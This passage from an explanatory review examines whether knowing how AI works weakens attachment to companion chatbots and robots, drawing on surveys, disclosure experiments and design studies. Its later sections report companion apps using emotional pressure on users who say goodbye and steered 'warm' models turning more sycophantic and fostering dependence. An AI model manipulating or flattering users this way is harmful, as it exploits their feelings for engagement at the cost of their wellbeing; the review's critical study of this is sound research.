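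Among the 78 people who completed the chatbot task, those with a stronger desire to connect tended to anthropomorphise Replika more over the following three weeks (rank correlation ρ = .40). Loneliness had almost no correlation with anthropomorphism (ρ = .03). Some of the people playing word games also attributed mental states to the games, perhaps treating them as opponents, but how much they did so was not significantly correlated with their desire to connect.

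The result for loneliness is surprising because earlier research by Epley, Waytz and colleagues found that lonelier people saw more human traits in gadgets. One possible reason, which Guingrich and Graziano had noted in advance, is that people who have been lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and stop looking for contact, so they lack company without wanting it. The two questionnaires may have separated lacking company from wanting it, where earlier studies combined the two.

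Using Replika for three weeks had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, compared with playing word games for the same period. But people who anthropomorphised Replika more reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family, mostly for the better. In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between the desire to connect and this reported effect. They may have overestimated the benefit, since they scored no better or worse than others on a separate scale of social health.

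This trial is good evidence that people's desire to connect came before their anthropomorphism, but not that it caused it, because Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a game but couldn't randomly assign how much they wanted company. They also measured anthropomorphism rather than attachment and did not test AI literacy, so the study can't show whether wanting company matters more for attachment than knowing how the chatbot works. However, in both of their exploratory models, participants who initially thought of AI as having agency later anthropomorphised Replika more, even after controlling for their desire to connect.

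Cheng and colleagues measured attachment more directly, using a 15-item scale that covers emotional support, separation distress and the sense of a secure base. Among 375 people, anthropomorphism was the strongest predictor of attachment to AI. How people relate to other humans was also a strong predictor. Those with an anxious attachment style, who worry about being abandoned and want constant reassurance, were more attached to AI (β = .44; a rise of one standard deviation in anxiety went with a rise of .44 standard deviations in attachment). Those with an avoidant style, who are uncomfortable with closeness, were less attached (β = −.53).

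An always-available companion might appeal to an anxious person because it rarely fails to reply. That matters less to someone who doesn't want to depend on anybody. The students interviewed for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) showed a similar pattern, using AI in ways that closely matched how they related to people.

Personality seems to play a part as well. PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* describes research in which people high in neuroticism, a trait linked with anxiety and emotional instability, felt more intimacy with chatbots. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, found that neuroticism also helped predict loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. Only 12% of those users had first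 come for companionship, while 31% had been curious about the technology and 26% had wanted entertainment. Some people may well become attached to a chatbot they tried out of technical interest.

The coefficients for anxious and avoidant attachment are several times larger than the .08 that Jiang and Wang found for self-rated literacy. But the studies used different participants and scales, and none compared these traits with an objective test of AI knowledge. Knowledge could still matter most for people whose traits already incline them to attachment.

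### Whether belief or attachment comes first

Studies repeatedly find that anthropomorphism predicts attachment. This correlation is consistent with the middle step of the supposed chain, in which belief in a mind leads to a bond, but it would also appear if attachment came first or if wanting company led to both.

Studies that follow people over time can still leave cause and effect unclear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who saw the chatbot as a friend were slightly more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers controlled for their initial dependence. So were people who felt that the chatbot shared their emotions. But participants described how they saw the chatbot only in the final questionnaire, so some may have become dependent first and started calling it a friend as a result.

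Some evidence suggests that using an AI changes what people believe about it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), participants who used an AI for emotional and social purposes saw it as about 23% more human-like by the end. The more human-like the AI came to seem to a participant, the more their attachment tended to grow (r = .43). However, the change in perceived human-likeness did not differ significantly from that in a comparison group, so something other than the emotional conversations may have caused it.

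In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. They probably learned little about language models in those weeks, so a few conversations seem to have been enough to change how they saw the chatbot. The study didn't include people who had never had an AI companion, so it is unclear whether the same would happen to them.

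If using a companion AI changes what people believe about it, heavy users may believe it has a mind because they use it so much, whatever they knew when they started. A survey that finds many such believers among attached people would then be of little use for identifying who is at risk of becoming attached.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tried to determine the direction of influence by experiment. They recruited 46 passers-by at places like fairs, shops and a museum, only two of whom regularly used an AI companion. Each person read a description of a Replika called Jackie and then talked to it for 15 minutes. Half, chosen at random, read that Jackie thinks, reflects and has "deep mind and emotion", while the rest read that it computes its answers without mind or emotion.

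People who had read the first description rated Jackie 0.42 points higher on a seven-point scale (*p* = .04) for potential for connection, which covers feeling in sync with the companion and cared for by it. The description did not significantly affect whether they thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. People who believed before the study that AI can feel also saw more potential for connection. Loneliness had almost no effect on the link between seeing a mind in Jackie and seeing Jackie as a companion.

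This is weak evidence that belief can come first. With 23 people in each group, a few unusual participants could produce a difference of this size, and the descriptions did not clearly change whether people thought Jackie had a mind. The descriptions also differed in more than what they implied about Jackie's mind. The first promised a "warm personality" that offers meaningful social connections, while the second said that Jackie was built to simulate social functions, so participants may have responded to the promise of warmth. A first impression after 15 minutes also falls well short of attachment, and the average ratings were low in both groups.

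### Experts who became attached or saw a mind

People who understand a machine and become attached to it anyway are often used as counterexamples to the knowledge-gap hypothesis. A single genuine case shows that knowledge doesn't make attachment impossible, but not that knowledge makes no difference. Suppose that one in 100 ordinary users becomes strongly attached to a chatbot, but only one in 1,000 engineers. Knowledge, or something that goes with it, would then reduce the risk by 90%, yet a company with 5,000 engineers would still have about five attached ones. Newspapers would also be more likely to report their stories than those of ordinary users, because they are more surprising.

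The best-documented cases involve robots with no language. Julie Carpenter, then a researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 US military personnel who used robots to disarm bombs. They drove the robots by remote control, so they knew what caused nearly every movement. They told her that the robots were tools, but many named their robot, and some talked about it as they would about a person or a pet. They described feeling angry and sad when a robot was destroyed, and a few mentioned holding funerals.

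In the marble experiment that Waytz describes, people who controlled the magnet rarely talked as if the marbles had intentions. The robot operators had similar control and still formed some sort of bond, apparently without believing that the robots had minds. But part of their distress was practical, because a team that loses its robot may have to send a person to the next bomb. Some of the funerals may also have been jokes. The robots didn't offer conversation or comfort, so the operators' feelings would meet at most some of the four markers of attachment.

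Blake Lemoine's case is about belief more than attachment. Lemoine, a Google engineer, volunteered to test whether the company's language model LaMDA produced discriminatory language. In June 2022 he said publicly that it was sentient. Google put him on leave and dismissed him the following month. Before he lost access to his work account, he messaged colleagues asking them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away.

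Lemoine knew far more about software than most people do, but he had not built LaMDA, and we can't tell from his job title how well he understood it. He said his view rested on his religious beliefs because there was no scientific framework for deciding the question. If so, understanding next-token prediction better might not have changed his mind. Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. That would make Lemoine a rare exception among technical staff, though Google had an interest in saying so, and colleagues who agreed with him had good reason to keep quiet. There is no comparable figure for non-engineers who talked to LaMDA.

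In August 2025, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a general-purpose model that Anthropic had retired in July. Wired described eulogies and a closing ritual meant to bring the model back from the dead. One speaker said that perhaps everything she was had come from listening to the model. Given the city and the theme, many guests probably knew how a language model works, and at least some probably cared about this one. But the evening was also a party and partly a performance. Nobody appears to have surveyed the guests, so it is unknown how many could have explained how Claude produced a sentence, or how many were grieving.

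## What happens when users are told what the machine is

Researchers can test whether knowledge weakens a bond with a machine by telling a randomly chosen group something about the machine and then measuring how everyone feels about it. Surveys and individual cases can't show this, because people who know more about AI also differ in education, income and what they use it for.

Researchers have told people very different things, which fall into four messages: "it is a machine", "this is how it works", "it has no feelings" and "this is what it is designed to get from you". A person can accept one without the others, as Weizenbaum's secretary may have done with "it is a machine". Only "this is how it works" explains the mechanism, while "this is what it is designed to get from you" concerns purpose.

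The most careful experiments involve children and robots, and most of those come from a group at the University of Amsterdam.

### Showing children the machinery

The first attempts to show children that a robot was a machine did little to change how they saw it. Sherry Turkle and colleagues explained a robot's technology to children who had just played with it, and let them control it, but the children still felt companionship towards it. Bumby and Dautenhahn let children watch someone program a robot, and the children still attributed feelings and free will to it. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund and colleagues (2016) introduced a robot to 22 children aged 3 to 7 as either a friend or a machine before a ten-minute game. The two groups gave similar answers about whether it could think or feel. They differed slightly in where they looked during the game, and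 more parents in the "friend" group said their child had been talkative and not shy.

With 22 children, the study could have detected only a very large difference. But van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) suggested another reason for these results in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*. Children can believe that people built and control a robot and also that it has a mind, so learning about its programming doesn't contradict their beliefs. To change their view, someone would have to tell them specifically that the robot can't think or feel.

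### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

Van Straten and her colleagues tested this on 144 children aged 8 and 9 at Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot that made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. Nao said the same things to every child. An adult sitting beside the robot spoke up 14 times. She explained what Nao lacks to half of the children, chosen at random, and chatted with the other half about whatever had just come up.

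After Nao asked for the child's favourite colour, for example, one group heard that every colour comes in many kinds, and the other heard that "machines don't like or dislike anything". After the story, one group heard about dragons and wizards, and the other heard that the story had been put into Nao's computer beforehand. In demonstrations, the adult also had the child answer "pizza" to a question about fries and pancakes, an answer Nao couldn't handle, and turned Nao to face the wrong way, but it carried on. The two scripts were 512 and 514 words long.

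A second researcher then asked the children to rate their agreement with a list of statements from 1 to 5. The closeness statements included "Nao is a friend" and "Nao and I are becoming friends". One of the trust statements was "I feel that Nao can keep one of my secrets". The last column of the table gives partial η², here the share of the variation in children's answers that the difference between the two scripts accounts for.

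| Measure | Heard what Nao lacks | Heard small talk | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism (can think, choose, be happy or angry) | 1.60 | 3.53 | .69 |
| Anthropomorphism (a second scale) | 2.22 | 3.53 | .54 |
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 | .32 |
| Nao is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 | .26 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 | .08 |
| It felt like talking to a real person | 3.46 | 3.78 | .03 |
| Closeness (difference not significant) | 3.75 | 3.89 | .01 |

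The children clearly took in what the adult told them, though the largest effect may partly reflect children repeating what they had just heard. The first scale measured whether they believed Nao can think for itself, minutes after an adult had said that it can't. Van Straten and colleagues included the second scale for this reason. They also asked the children to place Nao on a nine-point line from human to machine. The informed children averaged 6.00 and the others 5.03, so even after 14 explanations, the informed children placed Nao nearer the middle of the line than the machine end. The sense of talking to a real person also fell only slightly, as one would expect if that impression is partly automatic.

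Trust may have fallen because the children learned that Nao can't think, which is a good reason to doubt that it can keep a secret. But van Straten and colleagues also suggest the children may have felt Nao was hiding something, since it never mentioned the limits the adult kept pointing out. In that case, they were reacting to discovering a knowledge gap as well as to what they learned.

Closeness is the result that matters most here, because it comes nearest to a bond. The explanations may have reduced closeness nearly as much as trust. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the change in closeness runs from a rise of about 0.1 points to a fall of about 0.4, which overlaps with the interval for trust, a fall of about 0.2 to 0.7. The data therefore don't support so firm a conclusion as the one Van Straten and colleagues draw, that children's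 feelings of friendship don't depend on how they see the robot. Their paper also points out that children of this age feel close to television characters, animals and imaginary companions.

The script also didn't tell the informed group that a research assistant in the same room was controlling Nao, a basic fact about how the robot worked. Most of the children didn't notice this.

### Revealing the operator, and letting the robot explain itself

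In the Amsterdam group's next experiment, *The wizard and I* (Van Straten, 2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot whose remote control was either hidden or in plain view. Those who knew about the operator thought Nao was less autonomous and less humanlike, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. Nao also described itself to some of the children, which made it seem less similar to them but did not affect closeness or trust.

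*Anthropomorphism of Robots* reports an experiment in which adults saw a robot as more humanlike when they believed a person was controlling it. The researchers suspect that participants were really describing the operator. Learning about an operator is an unusual way to learn how a machine works, because it replaces the mind users imagine in the robot with a real person's. A companion chatbot normally has no operator, so explaining how it works removes the imagined mind without replacing it with a real one.

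In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 talked to a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or did not. Children who were told this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. In a mediation analysis, the children's tendency to anthropomorphise the robot mediated both effects, and how similar to themselves they thought it was also mediated the effect on closeness.

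### Why closeness fell in one study and not the other

Sample size could explain why the larger study found an effect and the smaller one did not. Suppose that hearing a robot has no feelings reduces closeness by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. A study of 144 children would then find a significant fall about 44% of the time, and a study of 276 children about 70% of the time.

The speaker may matter too. In 2020, the researchers chose an adult to explain the robot's limits because children would find her more credible, and because a robot that does this itself seems self-aware. By that reasoning, the robot's own statement in 2023 should have had less effect. But children may treat an adult's remarks as information about Nao, and Nao's remarks as part of the friendship. Since friendship is supposed to be mutual, the children in 2023 may have taken Nao's statement that it has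 no feelings as a rejection.

The two designs are also hard to compare. In the 2020 study, the robot behaved identically with every child, and only the adult's words changed. When the robot gives the explanation itself, the informed children hear it talk differently, and they may like it less for that reason alone.

I would be cautious about the mediation result as well.

In the 2020 study, anthropomorphism fell by 1.3 to 1.9 points, while closeness fell by only 0.14. If seeing a mind in the robot strongly influenced closeness, such a large drop should have reduced closeness noticeably. The 2023 mediation analysis also relied on a single meeting, so it can't show whether children felt less close because they saw the robot as less like a person, or the reverse.

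Either way, a bond remained. The informed children in 2020 still averaged 3.75 out of 5 for closeness. Van Straten's thesis, *The next best friend?* (2021), concludes that openness about a robot's limits changes the relationship somewhat but does not prevent it. She told the University of Amsterdam that it may therefore be possible to get the benefits of such friendships without deceiving children. CORDIS's *Future friends?*, the project's summary for the European Union, put more weight on the effect after the later study, noting that being open about a robot being a machine can reduce the sense of friendship.

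### Labelling a reply as AI

Research on adults has mostly tested the effect of telling people "it is a machine". Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how people felt after receiving supportive replies from a human or an AI, with or without accurate labels. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the AI's replies generally came across as more supportive, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. These effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by the human and the AI when the labels were accurate.

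Other researchers have found the same effect of labels. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, an AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled each one as human or AI. Participants rated the "human" replies as more empathetic, but this difference shrank the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice as slightly less empathetic (*d* = 0.27) and less reliable (*d* = 0.28) when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a human. Ratings were about as low for advice credited to a human working with AI.

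These experiments are less relevant to companion AI than they seem. They compare people who think they are hearing from an AI with people who think they are hearing from a human. Someone who downloads Replika already knows that it is an AI, so they learn nothing new from the label. The results are more relevant to a person who discovers that an online friend was a chatbot.

A label may also affect users without changing what they believe. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports on an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 adults talked to the same chatbot twice. The researchers introduced it once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant called "Sam". Participants wrote more to Sam, found Sam more comforting and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting. Most of them suspected that both were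 chatbots, so the name and introduction probably explain much of the difference. However, participants rated D12 as slightly friendlier, wrote to it with more emotion and trusted the two about equally.

In an earlier study cited in *Third-party evaluators*, people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited about equally whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. The label may matter less in a long conversation than when people judge a single reply, but the two studies used different measures, so they can't establish this.

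### Telling adults about minds and motives

Adults have been told "it has no feelings" much less often than children have, and the results are weaker. In Banks and Li's experiment, people read either that a Replika called Jackie had a mind and emotions or that it had neither. The description made only a slight difference to how much potential for connection they saw in it. By the end of the session, 12 of the 23 people who had read that Jackie had a mind and emotions agreed that it was a warm, empathetic entity, compared with six of the 23 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = .07).

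The chat logs suggest one reason why a description might not have a lasting effect. Some participants asked Jackie directly whether it had a mind or considered itself alive, so its answers could have reinforced or undone what they had just read. Nao couldn't do this. The adult in Amsterdam could also prove her point by having a child say "pizza", whereas a language model would respond to "pizza" as if it understood, which makes it harder to convince a user that it doesn't.

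Descriptions have clearer effects when people have no other information about the AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat and Manoli, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient increased people's belief that it had a mind, and their concern for its moral standing, more than calling it autonomous did. Participants only read about the AI, so the experiments can't show whether talking to it would change these beliefs.

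*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing the effect of telling users about an AI's motives toward them. The researchers told each of 310 people one of three things about an AI mental health companion: that it had no motives, that it cared about their wellbeing, or that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Everyone then talked to it for about 30 minutes. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA.

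People told that the AI cared rated its mental health advice higher, although the chatbots were the same in every group. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* explains that people who thought the AI was caring wrote to it more warmly and it replied more warmly, which reinforced their belief. The gap between the groups widened as the conversation went on. The descriptions had a larger effect on people who talked to GPT-3 than on those who talked to ELIZA, perhaps because ELIZA's fixed rules left less room for the tone of a conversation to build.

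Of the people told that the AI cared, 88% believed the description they were given, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Warnings may therefore be less convincing than reassurance, at least when the chatbot then behaves pleasantly.

This experiment tested motives that the AI supposedly had, but the relevant motive is the company's. "This company earns more when you talk for longer" is a different claim from "this chatbot will try to deceive you", because a user could believe the first and still think the chatbot is sincere. Some users might even side with the chatbot against its maker. No published experiment appears to have told users how a company profits from their conversations and then measured their bond with the chatbot.

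### Showing that the answers are partly random

Very few experiments have tried to teach adults how a language model works. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) did so indirectly in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*. A chatbot usually shows one reply, which hides the fact that the software picks tokens partly at random. The researchers showed each of 19 people a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, sets of ten answers to the same question. They expected the variation to make the model seem less like a person.

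Showing users ten answers to the same question had no significant effect on trust or anthropomorphism. The interviews suggest that people interpreted this demonstration of randomness in opposite ways. Of those who saw ten conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, one concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another found the variety very lifelike. A participant who had asked for advice on work-life balance said that a person answering the same question ten times would also vary the wording. Another saw ten matching answers about the density of Jupiter and Saturn and mistakenly guessed that the model was drawing on a reliable source or database.

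The study was too small to show that such demonstrations are useless. Most participants were computer science students, who tended not to anthropomorphise much in the first place, so there was little room for improvement. The study also showed people the variation without explaining its cause. Explaining next-token prediction might have prevented the mistake about the database, but nobody seems to have tested whether such an explanation weakens an emotional bond.

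### Which messages have changed what

The table brings together the results from children and adults.

| Message | Seeing humanlike qualities | Trust | Closeness, comfort or feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a machine" | Lower in one small study of adults; no clear change in children | Medical advice seemed slightly less reliable; no clear change for a chatbot | Adults felt less heard and less comforted |
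| "This is how it works" | Lower in children who saw the remote control; little change in the other studies | No clear change in children or adults | No clear change in children; no good test in adults |
| "It has no feelings" | Much lower in children; unclear in adults | Lower in children | Lower in one study of children but not in another; adults saw slightly less potential for connection |
| "This is what it wants from you" | A supposedly caring AI seemed more empathetic | A supposedly caring AI seemed more trustworthy | No test of closeness |

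Telling people "It has no feelings" has had the most effect, which fits van Straten's idea that people need to hear about the machine's mind rather than its machinery. But this message was also delivered the most forcefully. The children in the 2020 study heard a new explanation about every 50 seconds, while most of the adults read a label or a short description. The children were also told that Nao was a machine and that people had put its sentences into a computer, so the study didn't test the message about feelings alone. Nobody has compared the four messages at equal length and strength, so the pattern in the table may partly reflect differences in how they were delivered.

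Using this message with chatbots also raises a problem of accuracy. Hardly anyone would dispute that Nao has no feelings. Most experts doubt that current language models have feelings, but some disagree, so flatly denying it would overstate how certain the field is. "It produces these words whether or not it feels anything" would be easier to defend but might be less effective.

### From a first meeting to an established relationship

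All of these experiments measured first impressions. The longest conversations with a robot or chatbot lasted about half an hour, and none of the researchers tested for separation distress or other markers of attachment. A child who calls a robot a friend after 12 minutes may soon lose interest in it. According to *Children and social robots*, a thesis from the same university, just under 30% of children who had a robot used it consistently for eight weeks.

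Telling long-term users what the machine is could have a weaker or a stronger effect than telling new ones. The participants learned this before or during their first conversation, when they had nothing to lose by believing it. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year has a reason to resist the message and practice in explaining things away, like the Replika user who blamed hurtful remarks on "programming they don't control". *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people in long-running conversations who know that a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. But an explanation that has little effect in one session might have more over months, as the user notices the chatbot doing what the explanation predicts.

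The results for children may not carry over to adults. Children of 8 and 9 are still learning to tell what is real in the media, so an adult's explanation may tell them something a 40-year-old would already know. They are also used to being friends with things that aren't alive. In *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* (Kühne, Peter and colleagues, 2024), children who had seen non-fictional robots in the media were more likely to anthropomorphise a robot strongly, so more exposure to real robots doesn't necessarily make children more sceptical.

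There is almost no evidence on people who are already attached. Some laws now require chatbots to remind users that they are not human, but two researchers are still calling for studies of how these reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). One of them, Linnea Laestadius, says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that it would be a mistake to expect much from reminders when people have knowingly sought out a chatbot.

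A direct test would recruit people who already use a companion, give a random half an explanation of how it works, and measure all four markers of attachment some weeks later. It would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the non-significant fall in closeness in 2020. The experiments on companion chatbots have all recruited far fewer people, but a company with millions of users could find enough in a day.

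## How design creates attachment and exploits what users do not know

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot, so any difference in attachment probably came from the chatbot's behaviour. The experiments on disclosure, by contrast, mostly kept the machine the same and changed what people knew about it.

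### How a steering vector makes a chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues studied relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning things a chatbot does that build a bond, such as using humour, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience, gradually disclosing things about itself and showing investment in the user. A company would normally produce this behaviour through training or hidden instructions, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a more tool-like style, the relationship-seeking scores of chatbots that relied on written instructions fell by about four points on a ten-point scale, which could have ruined a month-long experiment.

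Kirk and colleagues instead altered the numbers inside the model while it ran. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. If *h* is the activations at one layer and *v* is the steering vector, the software replaces *h* with *h* + λ*v*. Positive values of λ make the model more relationship-seeking, negative values make it colder and more formal, and zero leaves it unchanged.

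To find *v*, the researchers used 15,896 training examples, each with a prompt, a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply. Let *R*₊ be the factor by which adding *v* multiplies the probability of the relationship-seeking reply, and *R*₋ the same factor for the relationship-avoiding reply. Training adjusts *v* to raise *R*₊/*R*₋ without changing the model's weights. Half the time, on average, it subtracts *v* instead and adjusts it to lower the corresponding ratio, so that the same vector can make the model either more or less relationship-seeking.

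The researchers applied the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a preliminary study of 297 people, ratings of warmth and sociability rose steadily with λ while the replies stayed coherent. As a side effect, warmer settings made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

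In the main trial, 2,026 UK adults talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomised the value of λ, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot had notes on earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons within each trial.

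The table compares the warm versions (λ above zero) with the cold ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial. Each figure is a difference in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.48 |
| Perceived understanding (feeling connected and understood) | +10.34 |
| Likeability | +7.40 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
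| How engaging it was | +5.44 |
| Reliance (wanting its help between sessions, acting on its advice) | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 |
| Helpfulness (not significant) | +0.22 |

These are average effects on people who were paid to talk to a chatbot, and some are small. The study measured separation distress with a single question each Friday about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, and a six-point rise does not amount to grief. The cold versions were colder than the unmodified model, so the differences would probably be smaller in a comparison with an ordinary chatbot. Still, this is much better evidence than the surveys, because it shows that a developer's choices can cause attachment in people who never asked for a companion.

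The effects on attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and weakened as warmth increased to λ = 1, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased over time. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.27, so the industry was moving towards the setting with the strongest effect. Human raters, however, might have scored the models differently.

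Familiarity with AI did not appear to protect people from separation distress. Heavy users scored 11.4 points higher on it than people who had rarely or never used AI, though they may have liked AI more to begin with. The trial also didn't vary what participants knew about how AI works, so it can't show whether an engineer would have reacted less to the warm versions.

### Less enjoyment, more attachment

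After the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones better. But separation distress rose by about two points a week on average, and faster for warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

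Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", a pattern known from addiction research. Users also felt less understood every week, and the decline was fastest with the warm versions. This counts against the possibility that the bond could be a healthy one that deepens as the novelty wears off, as in many marriages, because people in a healthy relationship should feel better understood over time.

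Separation distress rose while enjoyment fell for 23.4% of participants. Random variation in people's answers could produce a figure of roughly that size, so the comparison between groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 20 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The difference was one more for every 12 when a warm chatbot for personal conversations was compared with a cold one for discussing politics.

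At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session trial. The goodbyes are useful because they don't depend on people describing their feelings, but they are hard to interpret. Warm and cold versions received similar numbers of goodbyes overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one, possibly out of curiosity about how it would respond.

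Talking to a warm version of the AI for a month brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social life. The estimated effect on emotional health was −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06), so a sizeable benefit or harm is unlikely. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial of Replika also found no significant effect on social health. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this effect faded over the month.

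People who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.09 standard deviations). They were no worse off than people in the single-session trial, so the conversations probably did no direct harm, but may have taken time that people could have spent on something better.

### How a month of use changed beliefs about AI

When the trial ended, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI assistants *seem*. People who had used a warm version rated them 11.01 points higher than people who had used a cold one. The difference was 4.93 points on questions about whether AI assistants really *are* conscious, have feelings and are aware of themselves, though most participants still thought that AI is not conscious. In the single-session trial, there was no significant difference a month later.

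The questions were about AI assistants in general, so the right answer, whatever it is, was the same for everyone. Every group also talked to the same underlying model. People who got the warm version saw what that model produces when software adds a particular list of numbers at layer 31, and they learned nothing more from this about whether AI is conscious. Unlike the developers, the participants did not know about the list, and they seem to have treated their own chatbot's tone as evidence about AI as a whole.

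This suggests that the knowledge gap can result from using companion AI as well as cause attachment to it. A person could start with sensible views, use a warm companion for a month and end up further from the developer's understanding. This could also explain why frequent users of ChatGPT attribute more consciousness to it. However, the researchers measured belief in AI consciousness only at the end, so the warm versions may have raised it, the cold ones may have lowered it, or both.

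Participants also thought the warm versions were better at remembering earlier conversations, even when the chatbot had no notes on them. Giving the chatbot real notes had almost no effect on most outcomes. A user who feels a companion knows her may therefore be responding more to its manner than to anything it has stored.

### What companion apps reply when users say goodbye

A companion can be warm throughout a conversation, but it can also put pressure on a user at a particular moment, such as when they say goodbye. People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from engagement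 would want to keep them.

The researchers tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers looked for replies that used emotional pressure to prolong the chat. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

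De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Each person got one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange, with the plain goodbye worded differently, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

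| Jessie's reply | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it "didn't even get an answer" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
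| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye. Promising one more thing was the most effective and did no measurable harm to the app's reputation. A company that looked only at its engagement figures and complaints would have reason to keep doing it.

The absolute effects are modest, at less than a minute and a half of extra time. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, and people with their own reason to leave might be harder to delay. People naturally reply when someone has one more thing to say, so some of the extra messages may reflect ordinary conversational habits rather than a weakness that the app exploited.

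Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear one more thing, and anger helped explain why they wrote more in reply to the pushier messages. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it, including one person who reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

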